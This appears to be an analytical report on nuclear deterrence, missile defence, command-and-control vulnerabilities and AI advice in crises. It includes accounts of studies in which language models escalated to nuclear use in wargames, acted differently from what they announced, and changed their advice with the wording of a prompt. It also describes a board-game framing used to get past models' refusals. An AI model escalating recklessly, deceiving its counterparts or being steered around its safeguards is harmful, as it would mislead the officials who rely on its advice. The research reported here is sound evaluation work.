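The only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles works in this phase. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, all scripted. Commanders would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so the 44 would cover about ten objects, and a single missile carrying a dozen convincing decoy balloons could use them all up.

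In the terminal phase, air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors have to be close to the target, so they can defend a city or a command post but not a whole country. Terminal defence is the least threatening kind of missile defence to MAD, since a state that defends only its silos and command posts is protecting its ability to retaliate.

### The arithmetic of a shield

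Suppose the defender fires $k$ interceptors at each of $n$ warheads, and each interceptor independently has a probability $q$ of hitting. Then

$$\text{share stopped} = 1-(1-q)^k \qquad P(\text{none gets through}) = \left[1-(1-q)^k\right]^n$$

With four interceptors per warhead and a 60% chance for each, the defender stops $1 - 0.4^4$, or 97.4%, of the warheads.

| Warheads | Interceptors needed | Average number getting through | Chance that none gets through |
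|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.3 | 77% |
| 60 | 240 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 180 | 720 | 4.6 | 0.9% |
| 300 | 1,200 | 7.7 | 0.04% |

To have a 90% chance of stopping every warhead, the defender would need five interceptors per warhead against an attack of 10, or 50 in all. Against 300 warheads, it would need nine per warhead, or 2,700 in all.

North Korea is therefore much more exposed than Russia. If an American first strike left North Korea with ten warheads that could reach the United States, 40 good interceptors would probably stop them all. If Russia lost nine in ten of its deployed strategic warheads, it would still have about 180, and at least one would almost certainly get past 720 such interceptors. A defence that could not stop a full attack can look useful against what remains after a first strike, which is why rivals see it as part of a plan to attack. The physicists note that the planned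 American interceptors could greatly outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive such a strike.

North Korea could still retaliate against Seoul, which a shield over the United States would not protect.

The 60% figure is optimistic for an attack with decoys. The American system has intercepted 55% of its targets in easy conditions. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, around half failed on their own, and Israel and its allies stopped perhaps 60% to 80% of the rest. Those missiles were easier to stop because they were slower than intercontinental ones and Iran had given advance warning.

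Like the weapons in a disarming strike, interceptors could share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a design flaw or a good decoy makes every interceptor miss, and that otherwise each has a 75% chance of hitting. Each interceptor's overall chance of hitting is still 60%, and the chance of stopping all ten warheads is still about 77%. But when the defence fails, usually all ten warheads arrive, rather than just one as with independent interceptors.

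### What AI could add

AI would help most if it could tell warheads from decoys. A warhead is heavier than a balloon, so it tends to cool more slowly and wobble differently, and an algorithm that combined several minutes of radar and infrared readings might detect these differences. At present, the sensors on the kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that steers into the target, detect only points of light until the last few seconds, and the vehicle can receive little help from other sensors. Better software would need better data, much of which the enemy controls. The enemy can heat or spin its balloons and test some of them indoors, out of sight, so an AI would have to train largely on guesses. If it mistook one warhead in fifty for a decoy, it would miss at least one warhead in an attack of ten about 18% of the time.

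AI could also assign interceptors to targets more efficiently. Firing four interceptors at each of 300 warheads would take 1,200. If the defender instead fired one at a time and stopped after a hit, with a limit of four per warhead, it would use about 490 and stop just as many warheads. It would need to know quickly and reliably whether each shot had hit, and have time for a fourth. The United States has never tested its system this way.

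Cheaper production might matter more than either. The current interceptors cost about $70 million each, and their kill vehicles are slow to build and prone to faults. AI-designed parts and automated factories might make them cheaper, faster to build and more reliable. At a tenth of the current price, 1,200 interceptors would cost about $8 billion instead of $84 billion, which the United States could easily afford. About eight warheads would still get through, though. The enemy could also use AI to make better decoys, and decoy balloons are much easier to make than interceptor rockets.

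### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The Pentagon has since described a more modest start to the programme, now called Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), this stage is meant to counter a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

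Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60% of that spent on interceptors in orbit. The two estimates are for different systems, but the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on its design, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the gap comes from a smaller system and how much from optimistic costing.

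The orbital layer in the CBO's estimate would have 7,800 satellites and could engage up to ten intercontinental missiles launched almost simultaneously, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The satellites would have to fly low to reach a missile in time, and atmospheric drag there would limit their lives to about five years. Replacing nearly 1,600 a year helps bring the layer's cost to about $720 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

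That is $72 billion for each missile in the attack. Pimpale thinks AI could make military equipment in general ten times cheaper. If that were true of these satellites, the defence would still cost about $7 billion per missile, and an enemy could add an eleventh missile for much less. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that the CBO concluded the whole system could engage every missile in a North Korean attack, but that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it.

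Funding is already a problem. Congress provided about $24 billion for missile defence in a special budget act in 2025, including $5.6 billion for space interceptors, but the Senate's Republican leader indicated in September 2026 that a second such act was unlikely. In November a Republican-led committee cut deeply into the administration's latest request (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Democrats, who will control Congress from January, question the programme's cost and whether the country needs it. Guetlein himself has said he will not pursue space interceptors unless they are affordable (Bloomberg, cited in Adevărul, *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*).

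Technical progress is hard to judge. Guetlein announced in August that 12 contractors had passed the first ground tests of space interceptors. But by the end of November, officials had dropped SpaceX and four other companies from parts of the competition for performing poorly at that stage, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

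Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, who led the American Physical Society's study, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They also doubt that the more modest aims are achievable. In War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, they write that an unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine could involve 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. With four interceptors per warhead and the odds used above, the chance of stopping them all would be about 7%. Their forecast does not consider superintelligence, which might find a better way to tell decoys from warheads or build interceptors, but could not make a missile's engines burn for longer or keep a satellite in low orbit above one place.

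The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence gives leaders time and options in a crisis. This is plausible for midcourse defence, because a president who could stop a single stray missile would feel less pressure to respond at once. Boost-phase defence would have the opposite effect. Lamb and Grego calculate in War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that the defender could not confidently fire until at least 75 seconds after a launch, and would then usually have only 45 to 75 seconds to hit the missile. Nobody could consult a president in that time, so a computer would probably have to decide whether to fire.

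### Stopping the order

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. An attacker that could disable it would not need to find the other side's submarines to stop them from retaliating.

States protect these systems partly by isolating them from the internet, so that an intruder needs some other way to reach the equipment. But isolation can fail, as it did around 2010, when the Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that was cut off from the internet.

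Old equipment also helps protect nuclear command systems from cyberattack. Until 2019 the US Air Force sent nuclear messages through a system that used eight-inch floppy disks, and few hackers or AI models have much experience with such machines. The United States is now modernising its command systems, which should make them more reliable but will also give attackers more software to study.

Redundancy is probably the strongest protection. American launch orders can travel by cable, satellite, ground radio and aircraft. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of blocking each of four routes would block all four only 66% of the time. A fault shared by several routes could make the attacker's chances much better. In October 2010 a faulty circuit card disrupted a Wyoming base's communications with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes, although the Air Force said it could still have launched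 them from an aircraft.

An attacker would also struggle to know whether a cyberattack had worked. Satellites can show that a silo has been destroyed, but a sabotaged command system may look normal until somebody tries to use it. A realistic test could reveal the sabotage to the defender, and a routine repair could undo it without the attacker noticing. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many of its test launches had failed, but outside experts could not tell how many failed because of sabotage rather than bad engineering. North Korea successfully tested its first intercontinental missiles a few months later.

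Even an attacker that is 95% sure it has blocked the launch order accepts a one in twenty chance that the enemy's whole surviving force will fire.

AI could help an attacker find flaws much faster, and the weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 are a reason not to assume that encrypted messages are secure. The defender can also use AI to search its own systems for flaws, and it has the advantage of having the designs. Superintelligence might well find a way into an enemy's command system. But the attacker would still have to trust the superintelligence's prediction of what officers would do when their systems failed, including any backup plans they had never put on a computer.

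Cyber operations can be dangerous even when nobody intends an attack. Spies and saboteurs may enter a network in the same way, so a government that found an intruder in its early-warning system during a crisis could not be sure whether the intruder meant to spy or to disable the system.

### How a threatened state could respond

The simplest way for a state to overcome missile defence is to add warheads. If the United States needs four interceptors to stop each warhead, it must buy four more for every warhead Russia adds. A state can also evade the defences. Russia has developed a glide weapon, Avangard, that manoeuvres to avoid interceptors, and China has demonstrated technology for attacking from orbit, which could let its weapons approach from an undefended direction. Interceptors in space would also be targets. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2026 that Russia was developing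 a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could disable thousands of other satellites, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*.

These weapons are expensive, but unlike launch on warning, most do not require leaders to decide any faster. Launch on warning saves the missiles from destruction and gets the order out before an attack can cut communications. It also helps against missile defence, because the defender faces the whole force instead of the tenth that might have survived an attack.

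Launching before an incoming missile lands leaves a leader very little time to think. The missile's flight takes half an hour, but radars have to confirm the satellite warning and officers need time to carry out an order, so the leader may have less than ten minutes to decide. Lamb and Grego cite reports that China is considering a higher level of alert for its long-range missiles, which would make them harder to destroy and easier to launch by mistake.

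Another answer is to let other people launch if the leaders cannot. President Eisenhower secretly gave some American commanders this authority in the 1950s. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters may order retaliation or forbid it, and an attacker does not know which. Cutting off a British submarine's communications could therefore cause the retaliation that the attacker was trying to prevent.

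The Soviet Union built a partly automated version called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Russian officers have said it still works. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and its instruments would then monitor for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the high command. If both occurred, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

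Perimeter could make a crisis safer, because a leader who doubted an alarm could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. But a cyberattack or a technical fault could cut contact with the high command. If that happened around the time of an accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion, the officers in the bunker might conclude that their government was dead.

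North Korea put a similar threat into law in September 2022. If an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, those forces must strike "automatically and immediately" according to plans made in advance. The law was probably aimed at South Korea, which had openly discussed killing North Korea's leaders in a war. It is unclear whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders. The law also permits nuclear use when North Korea judges that an attack on its leaders is imminent, so a false alarm could lead to a nuclear strike.

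Such arrangements can preserve deterrence because an attacker can no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing a few people or cutting a few cables. But they also raise the risk of accidental war, because more people or machines can start one. Suppose a country lets ten commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. If an attacker has a 50% chance of silencing each of them, independently, the chance that at least one can still retaliate is 99.9%. But if each commander has one chance in a thousand of launching by mistake in any year, the country has about a 1% chance of an accidental launch every year, and nearly 10% over a decade. With a single commander, the yearly risk would be a tenth as high, but an attacker would have a 50% chance of preventing retaliation.

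## Would AI warning and advice calm a crisis?

States that launch on warning need the warning to be right. AI might help by quickly weighing data from many sensors. It might also estimate how likely a rival is to attack, suggest moves that tired officials have missed, and help two governments agree on terms. But an AI that is wrong, or that people trust too much, could do a lot of harm in the few minutes a leader has to decide.

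### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to judge whether the attack was real. He decided it was a computer error, and he was right. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

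Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had passed the warning on. The leaders might instead have waited for their radars to confirm the warning, so it is hard to say how close the world came to war.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the radars showed nothing. To reach the same conclusion for good reasons, an AI would have needed to know:

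- what sunlight on high cloud looks like from that orbit, at that hour and season;
- when the radars should have seen something, since a missile is invisible to them until it rises above the horizon;
- how the United States would probably begin a nuclear war;
- how often the satellites were wrong.

The first two suit a computer well. Software can calculate where the sun will glint off clouds and check for it constantly, but somebody has to think of the problem first, and the system was too new to have much of a record. Software can also keep track of how much weight to give a blank radar screen, which is meaningless in the first few minutes but very significant a quarter of an hour later.

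Petrov's reasoning about American strategy is harder to automate, and it is less reliable than it looks. In November 1979 a training exercise got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. A rule that treats small attacks as false alarms and large ones as real would have given the wrong answer. American officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly. An enemy that knew the rule could also start a real war with five missiles aimed at Moscow.

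### Fewer alarms, more trust

Let $p$ be the chance of an attack on a given night, $h$ the chance that the system detects a real attack, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a quiet night. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

With $h$ at 99%, this gives:

| Chance of attack that night | If 1 quiet night in 1,000 brings a false alarm | If 1 in 10,000 does |
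|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

An AI that made false alarms ten times rarer would be an improvement, but each remaining alarm would be more convincing. A crisis adds far more to how convincing an alarm is. With the same system and the same faults, the probability of an attack that leaders infer from an alarm rises from 9% to 91% in a crisis, because they already think an attack is fairly likely, and they may be wrong about that.

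People may also trust an AI warning system more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose officers believe 1% of the false alarms from a system they know to be unreliable. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but officers come to rely on it and believe 20% of them, the risk of a mistaken launch doubles.

This habit is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that people using automated systems, in aviation for example, overlook problems the system fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. The effect varies with the task, the screen design and who is accountable. One possible remedy is to make users think slowly and deliberately. An officer with ten minutes can't do much of that, so most of the effort to counter the bias would have to come beforehand, perhaps through drills in which the AI is sometimes set up to be wrong.

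Somebody must also choose how confident the system has to be before it raises an alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) makes a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, whose use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. A state that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack will be tempted to set this threshold low, which would cause more false alarms.

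Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think or to telephone the other side. But armed forces could use up the time saved. If AI confirmed an attack in two minutes instead of six, planners might expect leaders to decide four minutes sooner. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value in minutes, before people could step in. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed in the same way.

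### Fake attacks and fake messages

An enemy could deliberately fool warning satellites, as clouds did by chance in 1983. Researchers have often shown that an AI can misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Software that detects missile launches might have similar weaknesses, which an attacker could use to hide a real launch. A terrorist group or a third country might instead fake a launch, hoping to start a war between others.

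Fake messages are much easier to make. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by tweeting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings of real people, could make such stories more persuasive. In March 2022 one showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It failed partly because it was crude, and partly because his government had warned people to expect one and he quickly posted a genuine video. There might not be time for a correction if missiles seemed to be on their way.

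Deepfakes also give leaders a reason to doubt genuine messages, including an offer to stand down. A hotline with digital signatures would help, especially if it used post-quantum cryptography.

### Forecasting a war

Better forecasts could calm a crisis by showing that the other side probably does not intend to attack. AI has become good at forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually compares how well models and people estimate the chances of future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, so lower is better. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026.

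This kind of test works poorly for nuclear war. If the true chance each day was one in 10,000, a forecaster who always said zero would on average get a nearly perfect score of 0.0001, even though the forecasts would be useless. A leader would therefore have to rely on an AI's record with elections, prices and smaller wars, and hope that its skill carried over to nuclear war.

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to forecast the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. This contributed to a second scare in 1983, when they put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. An American who saw those preparations without knowing the reason could have mistaken them for the start of an attack.

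A modern AI is trained on a far wider range of text, but it could still repeat its owner's assumptions. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI playing Russia through about 24 hours of crisis. The attachés and outside specialists then judged whether its behaviour was recognisably Russian. That test is sensible for a training tool, but an AI could pass it by reproducing any mistaken beliefs the experts have about Russia, which would be dangerous in a real crisis.

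### What AI advises in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models in imaginary crises for several years. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play eight countries over 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions each day. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts that all five were prone to sudden escalation and that none became calmer as the game went on. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional clash between the United States and China, and found that the models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts'.

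In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three much better models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, they played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

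At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war was rarer. Payne counts three cases. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but the game's accident rule randomly escalated it.

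The models could often predict one another's moves, but this did not keep them safe. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened, and Gemini forecast a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. In another, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and the result was all-out war. Payne treats this as a failure of prediction too, but Gemini's forecast was close to what GPT-5.2 had chosen, a final nuclear warning, which the game's accident rule then escalated to all-out war.

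#### How much is due to the rules?

In Payne's game, the side that escalated more each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually lose ground, so it is not very surprising that none did. A real leader who used nuclear weapons might gain some territory but lose several cities.

League and Dawson, who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, tried a game without those incentives in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Their AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. Two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times and cannot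 say which difference from Payne's design mattered, but the instruction to win is an obvious candidate.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' escalation on their training texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, since models with similar training behaved peacefully in League and Dawson's first two games. Payne's earlier paper, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), also found that models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions across three geopolitical scenarios.

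The largest recent test seems at first to support the same conclusion. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the details and asking every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Recommendations to threaten or use them ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

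This is closer to Payne's 95% than it seems, because his games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. A 9% chance per decision would raise that to about 95%. An adviser that seems safe when it answers one question may therefore not be safe over a crisis that lasts for weeks.

#### Small changes, different advice

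Several experiments changed one thing about the situation or the instructions:

| Change | What the study measured | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a deadline | Games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% | Payne |
| Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Answers recommending nuclear threats or use, average of eight models | 10% | 31% | Jensen and colleagues |
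| Reasoning in Japanese instead of English | Launches recommended by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 37% | Touchent |
| Asking for thoughts on de-escalation | Average escalation score of a small Mistral model | 6.4 | 2.8 | Elbaum and Panter |

Some of these differences may be reasonable. North Korea is weaker than the United States and relies more on nuclear threats, so good advice to each might differ. The effect of language is harder to defend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models to advise a country that was already winning against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The prompt described the country's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians or morality. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often raised the moral cost anyway. Five of the nine models recommended launching in nearly every version, whatever the language.

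Touchent presented the problem as a board game because several models refuse to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. This makes the launch rates a poor guide to what the models would tell a president. It also shows that a model's refusal can depend on the wording of the question.

Elbaum and Panter find it reassuring that their model could so easily be made less escalatory. An instruction of under 50 words to think about de-escalation cut the number of nuclear actions to zero. But their score measured only escalation, not whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. The ease of the change is also a little worrying, since an official who wanted aggressive advice could presumably get it with a similarly short instruction.

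Officials might get different advice even without rewording the question. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five answers to the same question agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks three times has a 49% chance of seeing that advice at least once. An official who already favours the threat could keep asking and show the president only the answer that supports it.

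#### From games to real advice

A human wargame can change the people who play it. According to the European Leadership Network, the 1983 American game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, shocked its players and helped turn US policy away from the idea that anyone could control nuclear escalation. Panda and Reddie argue that games between AI models show only how the models behave. They do not show how a frightened president would respond to what a model wrote.

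That response matters most, because nearly all nuclear states have said that humans will decide on nuclear use. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, though he added that such systems already advise strategists. A good AI adviser could give a leader more options. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers, the models often combined those answers or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. But a long list of clever options can make a leader think that escalation is easier to control than it is.

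The experiments are better at exposing bad advice than at predicting war. A model that changes its recommendation when somebody repeats the question is unreliable whether or not a human has the final say. The exact rates of nuclear use are less informative, because they depend on the game and companies have since replaced the models. A more useful experiment would give the same crisis to experienced officials with and without an AI adviser, and sometimes have the adviser give wrong advice.

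### Threats that carry themselves out

A government might connect AI warning directly to its weapons to frighten its opponents. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a machine follows the same logic.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on 800 members of the British public, then on about 1,060 more with milder wording, and finally on 117 members of parliament (MPs). Everyone read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, the warning is vague. In another, he threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO uses them, and he will make the decision himself. In the last, an AI will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

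The public found the automated threat more credible. In the first survey, people put the chance that Russia would carry out the threat 12 percentage points higher when it was automated than when Putin kept control, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. The MPs saw almost no difference in credibility, putting the chance at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without. They also saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents, yet they were about 9 points less willing to cross Putin's line when the threat was automated.

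Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for a new technology, since nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs may also have thought that an AI threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. This is modest evidence, because only 117 MPs answered and the war was imaginary. In the survey, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on, which would be hard to do in practice. If an opponent doubts that it is on, the threat becomes much less effective, but the risk of an accident remains.

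An automated threat also removes the person who could decide that an alarm is false. The Soviet Perimeter system still left the final decision to officers in a bunker. In the survey's scenario, a false alarm like the one in 1983 would launch a nuclear weapon.

### Advice to one side and tools for both

Most military AI would advise one government in secret, which could make agreement harder even if the advice were good. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 5 by fighting a war, whoever won. If both think they have a 50% chance of winning, each expects 45 from fighting, and any division that gives each side between 45 and 55 is better for both. Now suppose each state's AI puts that state's chance of winning at 60%. Each state then expects 55 from fighting. Together that makes 110, so no division of the territory can satisfy both.

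If both governments trusted the same forecast, they could find the bargain again. But an accurate forecast requires military secrets, and a state with a hidden advantage would often lose that advantage by disclosing it to a shared system. A state with a hidden weakness would have even less reason to be honest.

Mediation may need less information. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about political questions such as immigration. The AI read everyone's opinions, wrote a statement that the group might accept, and revised it after the participants criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and discussion left the groups less divided. This is encouraging, but the participants had little reason to lie and no military power.

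Diplomats might still find such a tool useful for drafting the conditions of an agreement, which negotiators spend much of their time working out. When Jensen and colleagues let models choose only between cooperating with an arms control agreement and refusing, some refused about 70% of the time. When the models could also reject both answers, they did so in 14 of 24 cases, and each time they proposed cooperating with conditions.

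An AI mediator could also receive each side's private limits and announce only whether they overlap. If one state would pull its troops back by up to 50 km and the other would accept 30 km, a deal is possible, but neither may want to propose it first. Both would have to believe that the system was not passing their limits to the other side, which would be difficult if an American or Chinese company had built it. They could inspect the model and run it on computers in a neutral country. Each side would still be tempted to exaggerate its demands, as it would with a human mediator.

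Shared warning data might be easier to trust than shared advice, because it concerns facts that both sides can check. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Software that matched every radar track against announced launches would be useful in such a case and would not need to be especially intelligent. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange warning data, but it never opened.

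## Which new weapons of mass destruction are feared, and could AI defend against them?

Missile defences and warning systems deal with existing weapons, but the other half of Aschenbrenner's prediction concerns new ones, for which the evidence varies a great deal. Real epidemics and weapons programmes support the fear of engineered pathogens, while there are only a few fragile prototypes of mosquito-sized drones.

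### The weapons people fear

Engineered pathogens are the best-supported fear. Natural diseases already do some of what Aschenbrenner describes. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, and smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that bans such weapons. It is still conjecture that somebody could cheaply make a single organism that spreads silently and kills almost everyone it infects. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a pathogen could target particular ethnic groups is much more speculative, because hardly any genetic variants are found in everyone in one group and nobody outside it.

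A contagious disease is a risky weapon for a state because it would probably spread back to the state's own people. A state might still use one if it had secretly prepared a cure. Aschenbrenner imagines a state withholding such a cure from its enemies.

Small armed drones already kill large numbers of soldiers in Ukraine, but they are much bigger than insects and mostly carry explosives. Harvard researchers built a flying robot weighing a quarter of a gram, and in 2019 it flew without a cable for less than a second, under lamps brighter than sunlight. Tiny batteries store very little energy. A mosquito flies at about 2 km/h, slower than a light breeze, so an attacker would have to release mosquito-sized drones close to their victims. Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones are more plausible. Pruet and colleagues write that batteries for unmanned vehicles seem likely to improve somewhat in the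 next few decades.

Some new ways of delivering nuclear weapons already exist, such as Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile. Aschenbrenner is more worried about new designs that would let arsenals grow by orders of magnitude. That would presumably require either much cheaper uranium and plutonium or a bomb that needed neither, known as a pure fusion weapon. The US government has disclosed that it once funded research on pure fusion weapons and never got a credible design. Superintelligence might do better, but nobody knows whether such a bomb is possible.

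The last category is inventions that nobody has foreseen. Pruet and colleagues point out that CRISPR gene editing, quantum algorithms for breaking encryption and generative AI all came as surprises. In February 2026 they considered it an open question whether AI could make such discoveries. The proofs and cryptographic weaknesses that AI found later that year suggest that it can when the work is mathematical, but most weapons would also require experiments. Some expect unforeseen weapons because past centuries produced them, so a century of research done in a decade should too. This argument is reasonable, but it can't be used to predict what the weapons would cost or whether anyone could defend against them.

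### The falling price of destruction

Aschenbrenner argues that the "destruction/$" curve has fallen steadily from sticks and stones to nuclear weapons. He presumably means that a dollar buys more destruction than it used to.

The cost of developing a weapon and its cost per victim can move in opposite directions. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, and each later bomb cost far less. Nuclear weapons therefore made mass killing cheap per victim, but only states could afford to develop them. Aschenbrenner's worry about terrorists depends on the development cost, and the history of weapons up to 1945 doesn't show that cost falling.

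There is better evidence from recent decades. The drones that damaged Russia's strategic bombers in 2025 cost a tiny fraction of what the aircraft did. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. Reading a genome is much easier than engineering one, but the drop shows how quickly biological tools can get cheaper. Money is only one obstacle, though. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was rich and had trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed. It killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead.

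If $n$ independent states or groups have a weapon, and each has a chance $w$ of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1-(1-w)^n$$

If nine states each have a 0.1% chance of using a weapon in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.9%. If ten thousand groups each have a 0.01% chance, the total rises to 63%. Deterrence can make a government with cities to lose unlikely to use the weapon, but it works much less well on a group with no territory or an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. A cheap weapon could therefore be more dangerous overall than a more destructive one that only nine governments can afford.

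### What AI has done for beginners

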